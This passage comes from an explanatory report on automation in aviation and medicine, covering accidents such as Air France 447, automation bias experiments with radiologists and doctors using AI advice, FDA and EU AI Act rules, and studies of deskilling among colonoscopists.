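A close match did happen in Panama, although the software was an ordinary planning program, not AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes it in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). Staff at a cancer hospital used the program to calculate how long to irradiate each patient, allowing for metal blocks that shield healthy tissue. The program accepted at most four blocks, but staff who wanted five found they could enter several as one. When they did this in a certain way, the program calculated treatment times up to twice as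 long as the correct ones and gave no warning. The hospital overexposed 28 patients, and the agency's team attributed at least five deaths to the radiation. As at San Francisco, the users had a reasonable but false idea of what the machine was doing, and the manual didn't correct it.

### Air France 447: the automation handed back control

The autopilot on an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic at 2:10:05 a.m. on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was on a break, and two co-pilots were flying. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

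The loss of airspeed readings was temporary, and there was a procedure for it. BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that nothing else had gone wrong. Startled, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply and kept it up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, although at one point it sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

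The cockpit displays and alarms gave the pilots little help. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, not the cause. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director reappeared and at times showed a command to raise the nose. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it depended on as invalid. As a result, it stopped and restarted while the aircraft was still stalled.

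Better pilots might have recovered, but the BEA was wary of attributing the accident only to the crew. It studied other flights that had lost their speed readings and found that almost every crew that heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. The co-pilots in the accident had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. The wider safety system had assumed that any crew would steady the aircraft first and then find the right page of instructions. That assumption was a fault in the system because it fails for many crews.

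Air France 447 also complicates Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously. A light and a loud noise signaled the autopilot's failure, so the crew knew at once that it had stopped working, but they had no idea why.

Most clinical AI has no equivalent of this accident. If a triage tool goes down, radiologists return to reading scans in the order they arrive, which may delay an urgent case but gives them time to think. The danger is real where software controls a treatment from minute to minute. In 2024 a fault made an iPhone app from Tandem, an American insulin-pump maker, crash and restart repeatedly. This drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected, perhaps overnight. By mid-April the company had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. A patient whose pump shut down had to manage alone, as the pilots did, but usually had hours rather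 than minutes to fix the problem.

### A digital copilot

Ong and colleagues think "autopilot" is the wrong metaphor for most clinical AI and propose "digital copilot". In their version, the clinician is the pilot in command and stays accountable for the overall judgement, while the software contributes speed, consistency and pattern recognition. They plot automation against agency, the control the clinician keeps, and argue that medicine should aim for high levels of both. With high automation and low agency, clinicians become complacent.

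The proposal includes one practical rule from the cockpit, that pilots must understand what the automation is doing at all times. When they no longer do, they reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again. A doctor can do the same by setting the program's output aside and starting from the patient. The rule would have helped at San Francisco if someone had noticed the confusion in time.

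Ong and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI fits the autopilot comparison poorly. Autoland has fixed operating limits and standard alerts, but the researchers consider it an open question whether engineers can build comparable limits into a language model. A hospital can restrict the tasks people use a chatbot for, but the chatbot may still give a wrong answer to a permitted question.

A human copilot also has a licence to lose, which the software does not, and can be asked to explain a decision. A language model will give a reason on request, but Ong and colleagues note that the reason may not reflect valid reasoning. If the software can't carry responsibility, the word "copilot" may mislead people into expecting it to share that responsibility. Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making* states the usual position that clinicians remain accountable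 for diagnoses and treatments whatever the AI contributed. Ong and colleagues accept that this is too simple, and say that developers and hospitals must also share accountability.

Human copilots don't always explain themselves either. The pilot flying Air France 447 never said what he was trying to do, and his colleague couldn't easily see how he was moving the controls. The second pilot on the Asiana flight was an instructor, yet that crew also had someone who could have explained himself and didn't. But people have an advantage, because training can change this, and airlines have spent decades on it. Ong and colleagues argue for their proposal but don't test it, so nobody yet knows whether clinicians who think of an AI tool as a copilot check it more carefully.

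### Insulin pumps and anaesthesia

Automated insulin delivery is the closest thing in medicine to an autopilot. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump to keep glucose near a target. In most systems the patient still has to enter meals. If the sensor signal drops out, the pump goes back to a preset rate and alerts the user, which happened often enough with early models to annoy people.

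The evidence is good by the standards of medical software. Brown and colleagues, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), assigned 112 patients to an automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time that patients' glucose was in the target range rose from 61% at the start to 71% during the trial with the automated system, and stayed at 59% without it. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One patient using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous effect of too little insulin. As the Tandem fault shows, a six-month trial of 168 people won't reveal every way such a system can fail.

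Anaesthesia has similar systems, which use brain activity to adjust the flow of the anaesthetic propofol. *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* (Pasin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 12 randomised trials with 1,284 patients. The automated systems kept patients at the intended depth for more of the time than manual control did, and patients woke slightly sooner. The trials were far too small to detect a harm that affects one patient in several thousand, and an anaesthetist was present throughout. Ong and colleagues say that clinicians must know such a system's limits and when to switch to manual control. These systems are therefore true autopilots, and they carry the same risk that the person supervising them stops paying attention.

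These devices have a measurable target and quick feedback, which is probably why they work. Many of them are not clinical AI in the sense used here, because they run on fixed control formulas rather than software that learned from data. Their record is therefore weak evidence about a program that reads mammograms, which gets no new measurement five minutes later to correct it.

### When no doctor reads the scan

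Some clinical AI programs do at least part of their work without a clinician in the role of pilot in command. The legal article *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* distinguishes between AI that makes suggestions, partially automated systems that make decisions but request human input in certain cases, and fully automated systems.

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. A member of staff photographs the retina in an ordinary clinic, and the program returns one of two results: refer the patient to a specialist, or test again in a year. According to Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, general practitioners can act on a positive result without interpreting the photographs themselves. Most of them couldn't do so anyway. Holding them accountable for the diagnosis would give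 them what Bainbridge called an impossible task, checking a decision they couldn't make themselves. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability instead.

The program is in some ways closer to autoland than the assistive products are. It works with a specified camera and on specified patients, and it rejects photographs that are too poor to read. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. That accuracy is useful for patients who might otherwise have had no eye test, but the program still missed about one in eight people with the disease.

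ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays with no radiologist. It issues a report only when it rates an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and passes all others to a person. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. It would have cleared 130 of them, about 8.5%, but ten of those were abnormal, one critically so. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities, but radiologists often leave out trivial findings on purpose, so the comparison makes them look worse than they were.

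Nobody can catch those ten errors as they happen, so telling clinicians to stay alert is useless here. A hospital can only have radiologists re-read a large sample of the cleared X-rays later. If they re-read 300 and find no serious disease, the program could still be missing serious disease in as many as 1% of the X-rays it clears. In a hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and lets the program clear 8.5% of them, that would be 85 patients a year.

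## Do clinicians trust AI too much?

A person still checks the answers of most clinical AI, so patients' safety depends partly on how well that person checks. Psychologists who studied cockpits in the 1990s found that people check automated advice less than they should, a tendency they called automation bias. It covers two kinds of error. A commission error means following a wrong prompt, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for tests because a program has marked a harmless shadow on her mammogram. An omission error means missing something because the machine gave no prompt, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the program didn't mark.

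### The cockpit experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

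Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

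The aided students still did better overall because the aid was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people do much worse when it fails.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, but said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone did not justify doing so. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also tested pilots in a simulator and found that they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. If doctors are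 like these pilots, asking them is a poor way to find out whether they checked an AI's answer.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

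| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. They still gave the wrong grade more often than not when the AI suggested a wrong one. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested a higher grade than the image deserved, an error that would tend to send healthy women for further tests.

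The figures do not show how often this happens in a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions, and no patient's care depended on the answers. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, would expect a far lower error rate from a system in clinical use. The high error rate exaggerates how much the bias lowers accuracy. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced reader would grade about 62% of mammograms correctly with a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, and about 77% with one that was wrong 5% of the time. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the bias itself, since readers who meet frequent mistakes have more reason to become suspicious.

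The comparison also lacks a group reading without AI. Accuracy was 79.7% when the AI's suggestion was correct, which presumably helped, so the fall to 19.8% includes the loss of that help as well as the harm done by a wrong suggestion.

### Cancers the program did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action* (2026), tested omission errors with a commercial AI tool and did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the English NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases on their own. Six weeks later they read them again with the tool, which marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. Readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with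 it.

False marks did not cause the same harm. On 14 healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one of them, the tool marked three areas but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10. The number of readers who wrongly reported a suspicious area on that mammogram fell from six to two, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. This difference is small compared with the 32-percentage-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at many of the tumours and decided they were harmless. The study had only ten readers and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so it is weak evidence of how many cancers are missed this way in ordinary screening. But it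 shows that experienced readers can miss cancers with an AI tool that they would have found without it.

### Flawed advice from language models

A language model gives a doctor a written opinion instead of a mark on an image, and doctors may find a fluent opinion harder to doubt. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

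Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. Only half the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average effect. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

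The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

Experience protected doctors better in a smaller randomised experiment in Turkey. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases, written as reports without images. Each came with a percentage risk of cancer, which was either reasonable or deliberately wrong. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. On the cancer cases, their score fell from 92% to 48%. Senior trainees, who had all completed a breast imaging placement, scored 90.7% across all cases with reasonable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

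The senior trainees may have had an easier task than the experienced radiologists in the German-led mammography experiment. Atman and colleagues gave the trainees a written description of what the scan showed, and the wrong estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points. A trainee who read a description of an obvious tumour next to a low risk score had a clear contradiction to notice, which a radiologist looking at a faint shadow does not have.

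Part of the problem may be that doctors find it hard to reject advice from any source, human or machine, when the evidence is unclear. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The cockpit experiments, by contrast, established that people watch less carefully when they have an automated aid.

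### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians also reject correct AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would give more correct answers, but it wouldn't help a doctor who dismissed them.

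Alarm fatigue is a more familiar reason that people ignore good advice. Staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to all of them, or stop responding. Ignoring any single alarm can be reasonable. Sánchez notes that about 88% of alerts from one widely used sepsis score were false, so a nurse who ignored one would be right about seven times in eight. Airline crews that lost their speed readings, as the crew of Air France 447 did, also usually dismissed the stall warning.

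The same program can encourage doctors both to ignore its alarms and to trust it when it raises none. With the invented image reader that checked 10,000 people, eleven in twelve alarms were false, so a doctor who followed up every alarm would usually find nothing. A doctor who carefully re-read all 8,920 cleared scans would find at most ten cancers. Doctors who use such a program learn that its alarms are often wrong and that the scans it clears are almost always clear. Lisanne Bainbridge's warning about how briefly people can watch for rare events applies directly to re-reading cleared scans.

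### What over-trust costs

An invented example shows how much the number of missed cancers depends on the doctor's behaviour. Of 1,000 cancers, an AI program misses 100 and a doctor reading alone misses 200. If they work together and the doctor accepts every correct flag from the program, the pair can miss only cancers among the program's 100 misses.

A doctor who reads independently finds 80 of those 100 cancers, the same share as she would of any others, while one who defers to the program finds only 20.

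| Who reads | Cancers missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 200 |
| AI alone | 100 |
| AI and a doctor who reads independently | 20 |
| AI and a doctor who defers | 80 |

Over-trust cuts the number of extra cancers the doctor finds, beyond those the AI finds, from 80 to 20. But together they still miss 120 fewer cancers than the doctor did alone. A hospital that compared its results before and after buying the program would see a clear improvement, but couldn't tell from those figures that it could have been larger.

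This may explain how AI-assisted screening can do well in trials even if automation bias is common. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. An eye-tracking study that RSNA (2025) publicised also found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and directed more of their attention to suspicious areas.

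The example overstates how well the independent doctor would do, because the cancers that a program misses are probably harder than average for people to find too. If she found them at the rates that Taib and colleagues measured, she and the program would together miss 29 cancers when she read without its help and 61 when she read with it.

The assumption that the independent doctor accepts every correct flag matters even more. If she wrongly dismissed 60 of the program's 900 correct flags, or one in 15, the pair would miss 80 cancers, the same as with the deferring doctor. If she dismissed one in ten, the pair would miss 110, more than the AI alone. Making doctors more sceptical therefore helps only if they become better at telling good advice from bad. The example also leaves out false alarms, which an independent doctor could help reject.

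### Which remedies work?

Researchers ran some of the first tests of remedies in the same flight simulator. Skitka describes a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Their training also varied. Some learned that they could check the aid, some learned that they must, and others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

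Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt reduced errors of either kind. Telling students that they must check had no clear effect. Teaching them about automation bias lowered the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change how many unannounced events they missed. These were students working for course credit, so the result may not transfer to hospitals, but it is some evidence that adding a checklist item or a colleague won't solve the problem.

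The evidence that making people feel responsible helps is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing extra accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

Many developers offer explanations, often as a heatmap that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the program. Abbate, Penco and colleagues tested heatmaps with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. When the AI's answer was deliberately wrong, they found automation bias in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and about 17% with them. This is a large improvement, but in a very small group of readers. The system that Dratsch and colleagues used could also show a heatmap, yet their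 radiologists still followed its wrong suggestions. Sánchez warns that such explanations only approximate how the program reached its answer, so a persuasive one may increase trust in a wrong result.

Dratsch suggested showing how confident the AI is in each answer. None of the experiments above tested this properly, although Atman and colleagues came close by displaying a percentage risk of cancer. Junior trainees said they trusted the wrong percentages less than the reasonable ones, but they still made far worse decisions when shown the wrong ones. A risk of cancer is different from the program's confidence in its own estimate, so the experiment doesn't rule out a better display. Any such display is unlikely to help much with a tumour the program never marked, because there is no mark to attach a number to.

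The most direct way to preserve a radiologist's independent opinion is to have her read the image before seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could set up its software to hide the program's marks until she has recorded her own findings. To defer to the AI, she would then have to withdraw a suspicion she had already written down, which may be harder than never forming one. Sánchez recommends that doctors list possible diagnoses before consulting an AI, but notes that nobody has evaluated the effect on their accuracy. Reading first could also make doctors more likely to trust AI too little, if committing themselves to an answer makes them more reluctant to accept a correction. It also saves less time than letting the program's marks guide the reading.

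Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers adjust the tools to miss fewer cancers, because the readers in their study could dismiss false marks but tended to miss unmarked cancers. In the worked example, halving the program's misses to 50 would also halve the deferring doctor's, from 80 to 40, even if the doctor were no more vigilant. Readers would have more marks to look at, however. They took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, and too many false marks would bring back alarm fatigue.

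### Automation bias in American guidance

American regulators consider automation bias when deciding which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that a clinician can independently review, provided it meets other conditions. The FDA explained its reading of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), which it replaced in January 2026.

The FDA's 2022 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, warned that users are more likely to accept software's advice uncritically when it gives a single answer than when it gives a list. The guidance treated software as a medical device if it gave one specific answer, including a risk score for a particular disease, or if it supported urgent decisions, because the user then has too little time to consider other information.

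The current version, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), keeps the definition of automation bias and the warning about urgency but drops the warning about single answers. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test could be used without FDA review. FDA review would still apply to a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, and to any program that analyses medical images.

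The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the change was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for a change this large. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) argues that the change is not fundamental deregulation, because many existing policies remain. The new approach is also easy to reverse. The FDA did not say that software giving a single recommendation meets the legal test, only that it would not enforce the rules for now (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*).

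The evidence does not settle whether dropping the warning was a mistake. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a single grade and had no comparison group that saw several options. The experiments raise a more serious doubt about the legal test itself, which depends on whether a clinician can check the recommendation. Skitka's students could check every instruction against gauges they knew to be accurate, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

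### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk, but the requirement does not yet apply to them. According to Sánchez, an amendment in July 2026 delayed it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems that the Act lists separately, rather than covering through product laws such as the one on medical devices, must comply from 2 December 2027.

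The evidence so far suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced one kind of error but not the other, and 20 hours of training did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice. Being able to override a system also helps only if the user suspects it is wrong. Sánchez points out that a doctor can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by signing a recommendation without examining it.

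Sánchez suggests that hospitals study how often clinicians override the AI, but the rate is hard to interpret on its own. A rate near zero could mean that clinicians accept everything or that the AI is nearly always right. A high rate could mean careful checking or alarm fatigue. To tell the difference, a hospital would have to look at what later happened to the patients, both when clinicians overrode the AI and when they agreed with it.

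## Do clinicians lose skills when AI helps them?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. It shows up most clearly when the AI is off, whereas automation bias affects how well a doctor works while the AI is running. But deskilling matters then too, because a radiologist who can no longer find a tumour on her own can't catch the ones the program misses. Airlines have worried about deskilling for decades, and researchers have tested their pilots for it.

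### What pilots forget

Flying by hand takes both physical and mental skill, and the mental part seems to fade faster. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering the next step, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

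Casner and colleagues tested whether the same happens to airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Only two said they ever practised with the main flying aids off, yet the group's handling skills were mostly intact. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and they had more frequent and more serious problems when they had to do so or to spot a failed instrument without an alarm. Their minds also wandered from the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew without aids.

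Physical skill fades too, according to Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots as they flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so automation may not be the only cause.

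In a 2013 alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the FAA warned airlines that constant use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It had seen more handling errors in flight data, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. In a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asked airlines to test pilots' manual flying and to encourage it on ordinary flights when the weather, traffic and crew's condition allow. Both alerts are advice, though the second also lists new training requirements, which include flying by hand after the speed readings fail, as happened on Air France 447. In 2021 the agency announced a survey of how airlines had responded, because it expected pilots to have even fewer chances to practise in future.

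Reading a scan is more like the mental part of flying than the physical part, so doctors' skills might fade fairly quickly. But spotting a polyp is also a trained visual habit, and only studies of doctors can show how long that habit lasts.

### The Polish study

Colonoscopy is a convenient place to look for deskilling because clinics already record how often each doctor finds an adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas more often prevent more cancers.

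Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that started using an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the detector arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the detector. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

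Before the endoscopists had the AI detector, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4%. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres.

The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, at a rate of about six per 100 colonoscopies both before and after the change. They found six cancers before the change and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm to patients.

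### Why the fall may not be deskilling

Like the early research on surgical checklists, the study had no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

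Those extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of patients had the colonoscopy. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they search for polyps. Some of the fall may also have been due to chance. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as tends to happen when high starting rates are partly chance.

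The results with AI are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors using the detector found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although chance could explain the difference. In an earlier trial, the same detector had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors lost so much skill within three months that the detector couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection rates both with and without the detector even if no one lost any skill.

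Some doctors who accept the result dispute what it means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors who rely on a detector may shift their attention to other work, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But finding polyps that the detector misses is one of those skills.

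In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real. One design they have proposed is a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in a random order.

### Studies that found no loss

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half the rooms had an AI detector, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 from the others, matched on recorded characteristics. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved in those rooms, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

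Doctors can improve through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the study had no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the detector.

More worryingly, in the same data, doctors had found more cancers in the rooms without AI. Henry and East (2026) noticed this in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* and suggested that the detector distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group gave the figures as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it for cancers, and 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas.

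Those percentages make the difference look larger than it was. The reply also gives the counts, which match the percentages only if the percentages are shares of all the growths found, not of patients. The detector found many more small growths, so the serious ones made up a smaller share of the total. In two groups of equal size, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, which is hardly a difference. The gap in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss.

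Okumura's group replied that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a doctor would be unlikely to overlook one with or without a detector. They think the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed in some unrecorded way. This is plausible, but it also weakens their own study, because the same difference could have affected the adenoma rates.

The best evidence so far is from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detector, then with one, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The table gives the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

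| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the detector was removed. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their gain, but most of this remaining gain disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of these seven doctors started with below-average detection rates and did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also had about a year and a half more training by the end, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

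Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way for both results to be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to waiting for the detector's marks might search less actively on a day without it, then recover the habit after a few weeks without it. If so, the Polish doctors had stopped using a skill rather than lost it, which would be easier to fix.

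There is even less evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched for studies of skill loss across medicine and found direct evidence only in the Polish one. Radiology and pathology studies have mostly measured how AI changes a doctor's answers while the doctor is using it. Most pathology studies did not even examine whether pathologists keep their independent judgement when the AI is wrong, according to *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*.

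### Skills that trainees never learn

An experienced doctor can lose a skill, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. Ong and colleagues call this "never skilling". People in aviation call pilots like this "children of the magenta line", after the coloured route that the computer draws on their displays.

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, describe a trainee planning an operation on a complicated fracture near a joint. Normally she would study the images, make a diagnosis and propose a plan, which a senior surgeon would then challenge. If the AI supplies the classification and the plan at the start, she may become good at checking its answers without learning to produce her own.

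None of the three colonoscopy studies can test whether trainees who learn with AI fail to develop the skill in the first place. The Polish doctors were all experienced, the Japanese study left out novices, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they took part. A before-and-after study can't detect the problem anyway, because a person who never had the skill has no better earlier performance to compare against. Researchers would have to compare how trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it perform unaided. Those who learned with AI might even do better, since a detector that points out a polyp they missed also shows them what to look for.

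### Remedies from the cockpit

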